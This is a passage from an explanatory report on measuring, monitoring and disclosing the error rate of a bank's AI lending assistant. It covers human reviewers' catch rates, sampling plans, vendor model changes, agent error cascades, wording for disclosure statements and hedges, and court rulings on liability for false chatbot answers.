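Ali and colleagues also match the amount of testing to the use. They rate autonomy from 0 to 4 and consequences from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up to get a level. The lending assistant has little autonomy but can affect decisions, which puts it at level 2. That level requires at least two attempts at each task and a check that graders agree. Independent validation and monitoring after launch become mandatory only at level 4. A system that only answers questions can never reach level 4, however serious its errors, so a bank should add validation and monitoring regardless of the score.

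### Human review has its own error rate

The tolerable rates above depend heavily on how many errors officers catch. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list expert review of every output as a control, but Breeden calls reliance on human monitoring "one of the great fallacies" in this field. He argues that attention fades during repetitive work, that people miss what they rarely see, and that they stop checking a system that is usually right. He cites Parasuraman's review of vigilance research, along with studies of airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts.

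Other research supports him on rare errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that this is partly because people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare. The assistant's wrong answers, at 1.1%, are about as rare as the targets in these experiments.

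Trust in the machine adds to the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which readers were right about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46% of the time. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that people became more likely to accept a mock system's false detections as the system became more accurate.

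Most of these experiments used images, and an officer who compares "80%" with a highlighted line of policy has an easier task than a baggage screener. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied a task closer to office work. Its 36 participants supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. *Transparent systems, opaque results* instead summarises research in which people relied on automation less than its reliability justified. Such distrust would waste the officers' time but wouldn't let errors through.

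These studies give the bank good reason to measure its officers' catch rate, but they don't supply the figure. Ali and colleagues conjecture that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of errors in fluent drafts with citations, and a smaller share as errors become rarer. If so, a more accurate assistant would reduce undetected errors by a smaller percentage than total errors. Suppose the error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.1% while the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%. Total errors would fall by about 70%, but undetected errors would fall by only about 40%, from 1.11% to 0.66% of answers.

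The bank can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the answers that reviewers check. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. The planted errors should go into a separate review queue, or the software should reveal them immediately, so that no officer acts on one.

Planting errors may be more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

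Changing the task is more promising. The assistant could require the officer to open the cited passage and select the line containing the limit before using the answer. The software can record whether the officer does this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures checking in a similar way, by planting one wrong figure in financial drafts and counting how many source figures an AI reviewer looks up.

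Breeden proposes that a second language model check each answer against specific assertions, such as "the limit matches the product table", and pass doubtful answers to people. If this checker had the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.97 used earlier, it would flag about 31 of the day's 800 answers, and about a quarter of those would be wrong. Reviewers would then find errors often enough to stay attentive, but one or two wrong answers a day would still go unreviewed.

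AI reviewers make mistakes, as human reviewers do. *The Harness Is the Model* reports that adding a reviewer based on the same model removed 33% of rule violations without measurably increasing needless refusals. For rules that involve dates or sums, the paper recommends ordinary program code instead.

### How large a weekly sample must be

Suppose that after launch the bank checks a random 200 of each week's 4,000 answers. If the error rate stays at 1.1%, it should find 2.2 errors a week on average. If it raises an alarm at 6 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 2.5% of weeks.

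The drawback is that the sample often misses a real increase in errors. If the error rate doubles to 2.2%, the sample would contain 4.4 errors on average and reach 6 only about 28% of the time. The bank would wait an average of 3.6 weeks for an alarm, and by then the assistant would have given about 160 more wrong answers than usual.

| Answers marked each week | Errors expected | Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one week |
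|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 2.2 | 6 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 400 at random | 4.4 | 10 | 1.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 at random | 11 | 19 | 1.8% | 77% |
| 200 from the riskiest tenth | 11 | 19 | 1.5% | 78% |

The last row assumes that the bank can identify a tenth of answers that contain half of all errors, perhaps by their low confidence scores. Marking 200 of those answers is as informative as marking 1,000 at random if the errors double in that group. But an answer that repeats an outdated limit with full confidence would fall outside the group, so the bank should keep part of the sample random. It also needs the random part to estimate the overall error rate.

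Combining four weeks of random samples requires no extra work. With 800 answers and an alarm at 16 errors, false alarms occur in about 2% of four-week periods, and the chance of catching a doubled error rate rises to 68%. However, combining the samples slows the response to a sudden failure, such as a search index losing a policy document. The daily set of fixed questions suggested earlier would catch many such failures sooner.

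People have to grade these samples themselves or check the automatic grader's flags. Otherwise, at the specificity of 0.97 used earlier, false flags and real errors together would set off the alarm in about four weeks out of five.

The bank should also decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. It could immediately mark another 800 answers. About 9 errors would suggest a false alarm, while about 18 would suggest that the error rate has doubled. Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures, so one wrong answer about a very large loan should prompt an investigation regardless of the weekly error count.

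### Vendor changes and revalidation

A vendor can change the model without any action by the bank. Payzun and colleagues note that a newer model may score higher on benchmarks yet differ in when it declines, how it cites sources or how sensitive it is to wording. They recommend treating a new model, search method or prompt as a controlled change, and repeating tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk questions. Ali and colleagues go further and call for evaluating the system again after any change, including changes to its human review.

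Repeating the full validation after every small edit would be impractical for a bank that updates its policy each month. The response could depend on what changed:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, host or settings | Repeat the full labelled test, reset the confidence threshold and measure the grader again |
| New instructions, search method or checker | Repeat the full labelled test |
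| Revised policy | Correct the answer key and test every question that the revision affects |
| New product, group of users or purpose | Collect new questions and set a new tolerable rate |
| Confirmed alarm | Find the cause, and restrict or switch off the assistant until it is fixed |

When the model changes, the bank should give both versions the same questions and read the answers that differ. Suppose the old version gets 9 of 999 questions wrong and the new one gets 12, having corrected 5 old errors and made 8 new ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. But if 6 of the 8 new errors involve exceptions to a general rule, the bank has found a weakness it would have missed by comparing only the totals.

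Agents could carry out some of this testing. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns that comparing an agent with manual work can credit the agent with improvements that came from digital records and scripted tests. The fair comparison is with the same scripted tests run without the agent.

Breeden wants vendors to tell users about every version update. A contract can require notice and let the bank stay on a fixed version until the vendor retires it. He also wants a fallback ready, because managers will hesitate to switch off a faulty system if they have nothing to replace it. Under his champion–challenger arrangement, a simpler alternative always handles a small share of the work. The lending assistant's challenger could be the search page, which officers would already know how to use.

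### Agents that act on their own false statements

Suppose the bank turns the assistant into an agent that reads loan applications, keeps notes, looks up limits and drafts approvals. The agent wrongly records a new flat as an existing one. It then retrieves and accurately quotes the 90% limit for existing flats, and drafts an approval for a loan above the 80% limit for new flats. Every later step follows correctly from the wrong note, so a check of the final citation would pass.

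Errors also add up over an agent's steps, as they do over the claims in a long answer. If each step independently had a 1.1% chance of producing a false statement, about 20% of 20-step tasks would contain at least one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "contamination" for an agent keeping and reusing a wrong state, and "cascade" for one error influencing several later events. For contamination, it suggests measuring how often false entries stay in the record, how often later steps use them, and how often the agent withdraws them. Correcting a false entry may not undo the harm, since the agent may already have sent a customer an offer based on it.

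Validators therefore need the full record of an agent's steps as well as its final answer. To locate the fault, Payzun and colleagues recommend rerunning tasks with one part held fixed, for example by supplying the correct documents. The bank can also require the agent to store a source with each note and have software check each note against its source before any step that is hard to reverse. If the agent had stored the line of the application that described the flat, this check could have caught the error before the approval.

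Human approval at such steps has the same weaknesses as other human review and can take a lot of staff time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A bank choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each needs to reach the tolerable error rate, since accuracy alone may not reveal the difference.

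## Writing the disclosure of remaining uncertainty

The bank's validators know that the lending assistant gives about nine wrong answers a day, but the bank's officers, customers and supervisor will know only if the bank tells them. An adequate disclosure gives an error rate for a stated use, explains how the bank measured it, and lists the changes that would invalidate the rate. A general warning that AI can make mistakes includes none of this information. Courts in Canada and Germany have also been unsympathetic to companies that argued users should have checked an AI system's answers themselves.

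### Four readers with different decisions to make

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs | Duty to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval committee | Whether to allow the assistant, and for which questions | Every figure, with its evidence and assumptions | No US rule specific to generative AI; Canada's E-23 will cover the assistant from May 2027 |
| Lending officers | Whether to use an answer or open the policy | The share of displayed answers that are wrong, the weak subjects, and the source of each answer | As above |
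| Customers, and courts if there is a dispute | Whether to rely on what the bank told them | A correct answer, or a clear statement that somebody still has to confirm it | General law on careless or misleading statements |
| Supervisor | Whether the bank controls the risk | The committee's version, plus a record of changes, alarms and exceptions | No US rule requires the bank to file it, but examiners may ask for it |

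The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe some disclosure as sound practice for the models that SR 26-2 covers. For example, if a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest "informing relevant stakeholders of those limitations". They also describe documentation as a way to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The guidance excludes the lending assistant, but a bank could follow the same practice for it.

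The bank can write one full statement and take shorter notices from it. The officers' notice has to give wrong answers as a share of answers given. The committee's figure is a share of all questions, so using it in the officers' notice would make the displayed answers look slightly safer than they are.

### A full statement for the lending assistant

The wording below uses the figures from the running example, all of them invented.

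| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Staff questions about written lending policy. The assistant does not decide whether a named applicant qualifies, and it passes all questions about the largest loans to the credit desk. |
| Definition of an error | An answer that contradicts the policy in force that day, or that would lead an officer to a decision the policy forbids. A wrong answer with a warning attached still counts. |
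| Error rate | On average, the assistant answers at most 1% of questions wrongly. In the test it answered 9 of 999 questions wrongly (0.9%), which was 1.1% of the 799 answers it gave. |
| Precision | The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6% of questions, or 2.0% of answers given (95% upper limits). |
| Coverage | The assistant answers about 80% of questions and declines about 20%. |
| Effect in use | At 1,000 questions a day, expect up to about 10 wrong answers on an average day, and about 200 questions without an answer. |
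| Assumptions | New questions resemble the 999 test questions, which were a random sample of real ones. People marked every test answer. |
| Known weak areas | Exceptions to general rules, recently changed limits, and sums that involve existing debt. |
| Version and date | Assistant version 2.3, with the model version, host and settings listed in the bank's inventory. Tested in November 2026. |
| What voids the figures | A new model version, host, setting, instruction or search method; a new product or group of users; or 6 or more errors in a weekly check of 200 answers, until the bank has investigated. A policy change voids them for the questions it affects, until the bank has retested those. |

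Readers can easily mistake "up to about 10" for a daily maximum. If the assistant answered exactly 1% of questions wrongly and the errors were independent, it would give more than 10 wrong answers on about four days in ten, and 16 or more on about one day in twenty. A manager who expected never to see more than 10 would wrongly conclude that the system had failed. Every shortened version therefore needs to keep the words "on an average day".

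The test result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank raised the confidence threshold until only nine errors were left. The conformal bound accounts for this, but the 95% limits are valid only if the threshold was fixed in advance. The weekly checks avoid the problem by providing a fresh sample. After four weeks the bank will have 800 newly marked answers, which it can use to replace the test figures.

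The bank also needs evidence for its list of weak areas. Suppose six of the nine errors involved exceptions to a general rule. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, so the bank should test exceptions deliberately before it tells officers that most errors involve them.

The last row of the table limits the effect of a policy change because this bank revises its policy every month. If every revision voided all the figures, the statement would hardly ever be valid and people would soon ignore it.

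### What "AI can make mistakes" leaves out

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true whether an assistant gets one answer in 90 wrong or one in three. An officer can't tell from it how often the bank's assistant is wrong, which questions are risky or what to do about them. The warning never needs updating, because it stays true however much the error rate changes.

It also appears beside every answer, so it does not help the officer decide which answers to doubt. The constant confidence score in the example from Yona and colleagues has the same problem.

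A notice with more information would still fit on the officer's screen:

> About 1 in 90 of the answers shown here is wrong, based on tests in November 2026. Take extra care with exceptions and recently changed limits. Check the highlighted policy line before you approve a loan.

Some lawyers may prefer the vague warning because a published figure can turn out to be wrong. The bank can reduce that risk by dating the figure and withdrawing it when one of the voiding events occurs. The vague warning is also risky, because it gives officers no reason to treat the assistant differently after its error rate doubles.

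### Using the developer's figures

Developers often publish test results for new models in a system card, and some of these results are more informative than an accuracy score alone. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, given earlier, list declined questions separately, so a reader can work out the coverage as well as the error rate. The test is also large enough that chance variation in the model's 26% error rate is only about 1.3 percentage points either way.

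The bank couldn't copy the 26% into its own statement, because the test didn't include the bank's policy, search software or confidence threshold. But a developer's figures can show what has changed between versions. If a new version declines far fewer questions than the old one, the bank knows before testing that its threshold will probably need to change.

A bank can also use the ten items in the statement as a questionnaire for vendors. A vendor may keep its code and training data secret but can still say which questions it tested the system on, what it counted as an error and how many questions the system declined. If a vendor advertises an error rate without that information, the bank should treat the rate as a marketing claim until the bank has run its own test.

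### Disclosing doubt inside the answer

A statement about the whole system gives an officer little information about a particular answer, so the assistant can also display the policy line it used and the date the line took effect. An officer who sees a two-year-old date next to a limit that changed last month has a reason to stop before using the answer, even if the model's confidence score was high.

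When the assistant declines, the reason matters as well. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence number is not enough, because a model may be uncertain about what the user meant or may lack the fact, and these call for different wording. The lending assistant could use messages such as:

- "Is this for a mortgage or a car loan? The limits differ."
- "The policy passages found do not cover holiday homes. Ask the credit desk."
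- "The credit committee has not set next year's limit."

The bank counts all three as declined questions, but the officer's next step differs in each case. With a plain "I don't know", all three would go to the credit desk.

The assistant could also answer with a hedge. Under the standard described earlier, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, the wording matches how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "The limit is 75%" would mean that the model gives that answer almost every time, and "probably 75%" would mean that it sometimes gives another.

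This standard applies to each answer separately, whereas calibration describes a large group of answers. But the standard allows a model to state an error without any hedge if it makes that error consistently, as with the outdated car loan limit. An officer who took an unhedged statement to mean "checked and correct" would be misled even by a perfectly faithful model.

Yona and colleagues also explain why training models to hedge is difficult. A developer needs examples of suitably hedged answers, but which answers should be hedged depends on the model's uncertainty, which changes during training. Training a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it has since learned would teach it to express uncertainty it doesn't have. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own uncertainty.

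### How closely models' wording matches their uncertainty

Ji and colleagues measured the mismatch in three openly available models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. They define the doubt in an answer by its effect on a listener:

expressed doubt = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

P is the claim, U is the answer and C is the question. Pr is the probability that someone who heard the answer would assign to the claim. If the question is which city is England's 29th largest, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". A second language model estimated the doubt expressed in each answer, and the researchers compared its scores with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

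The uncertainty expressed in the models' wording correlated only weakly with their measured uncertainty. Across three sets of factual questions, the correlation averaged 0.34 for the Llama model and 0.28 for the Mistral model. Many wrong answers had high entropy but confident wording, so users could not see the models' uncertainty even though it was measurable.

Ji and colleagues then adjusted the wording from inside the model. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model had answered with much expressed doubt, did the same for questions answered with little, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction r in the model's internal activity. While the model was answering, they changed each hidden state h to

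h + α × r

A positive α made the wording more doubtful and a negative one made it more assertive. By relating the adjustment to the semantic entropy of each question, they brought the wording closer to the model's uncertainty:

| Average over three question sets | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of wording with uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
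| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| All wrong answers | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Right answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Questions declined | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

Confident errors fell by 10 percentage points for Llama and 18 for Mistral, while right answers fell by about 2 points. In both models, about two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from giving fewer wrong answers, mostly because the models declined more questions. The remaining third came from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. The experiment is therefore better evidence for well-timed abstention than for hedging.

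These models are small and date from 2024, so the correlations may not hold for commercial models in late 2026. In 2026, Yona and colleagues still judged models poor at conveying their uncertainty, though they cite work in which models that reason at length express their confidence better. A bank that rents its model can't adjust the hidden states, but it could have software choose the wording, adding "probably" whenever fewer than nine of ten sampled answers agree.

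### Whether a hedge changes what the officer does

A well-matched hedge is useful only if people respond to it. Ji and colleagues cite research suggesting that overconfident wording can make people rely too heavily on a model's answers. Yona and colleagues expect honest hedges to make models more trustworthy, and compare a model with a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. They reply that a hedge can be local, such as a flag on one date or one line of code, so that it doesn't interrupt the rest of the answer.

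None of this shows how a lending officer would react to "probably 75%". Suppose the assistant hedges 50 answers in a month, of which 35 are right and 15 wrong. If officers check all 50, they avoid every error but make 35 unnecessary checks. If they ignore the hedge, they may use all 15 wrong answers. The hedge is worth having only if it leads officers to check more of the wrong answers, and if avoiding those errors saves more time than the extra checking takes.

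The bank can use a training exercise to test whether the hedge changes what officers do. It could give officers the same invented cases, show the hedge to a randomly chosen half, and compare how often each group opens the policy and how often it accepts a wrong limit. Asking officers whether they like the hedges would not show this, because people can approve of a warning and still ignore it.

Until it has such results, the bank should count hedged wrong answers as errors, as the statement above does. Otherwise a developer could lower the reported error rate by adding "probably" to doubtful answers, while officers kept approving the same forbidden loans.

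### What courts have made of false answers

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow. In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

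Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that the airline also gave no reason why customers should have to double-check what the chatbot told them. The tribunal did not consider the terms of the contract because the airline had not filed it, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have helped.

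DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the same approach in a decision of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany. A cosmetic medicine company's chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification they did not hold. The company argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and checks their answers. The court replied that general experience does not support this. In its view, many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines err less than humans, and the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

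After the complaint in the Hamm case, the company added an instruction to the chatbot and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court thought the company could have done the same before launch, because it was easy and the question was an obvious one for patients to ask. A bank that discloses a weak area but does nothing about it could face a similar argument, because the disclosure would show that it had foreseen the error.

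The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. One summary said that a publishing house was known for dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps run by unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, the regional court treated the summary as Google's own statement and issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making the claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

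Google argued that users could check the summary against its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not normally release anyone from liability for a false statement. The summary was understandable on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. Further explanations behind a three-dot menu did not change the result. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

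That last remark points to a difficulty for any company that hopes to shift responsibility to users with a disclaimer. If the warning were strong enough to make people verify every answer, the company would have little reason to offer the answers.

The Munich ruling may be overturned. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal, and The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the company repeating that "people can dig deeper and verify". Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It also lists rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg with similar conclusions.

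SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin case that was decided differently four days after the Munich ruling. Google's summaries had named a company's branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, partly because every statement in the summaries linked to a matching search result. SKW Schwarz concludes that a company runs more risk the further a generated answer goes beyond its sources. Keeping to the sources would help a bank less than a search engine, because the lending policy is the bank's own document.

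None of these decisions settled whether a prominent and specific warning would have protected the company. A customer of the bank might never see such a warning. If an officer reads a wrong limit from the screen and repeats it by telephone, the customer hears a bank employee state it as fact and doesn't see the notice on the officer's screen. The bank should therefore have the officer check the policy line before quoting a limit, and tell the customer plainly if the figure still needs confirmation.
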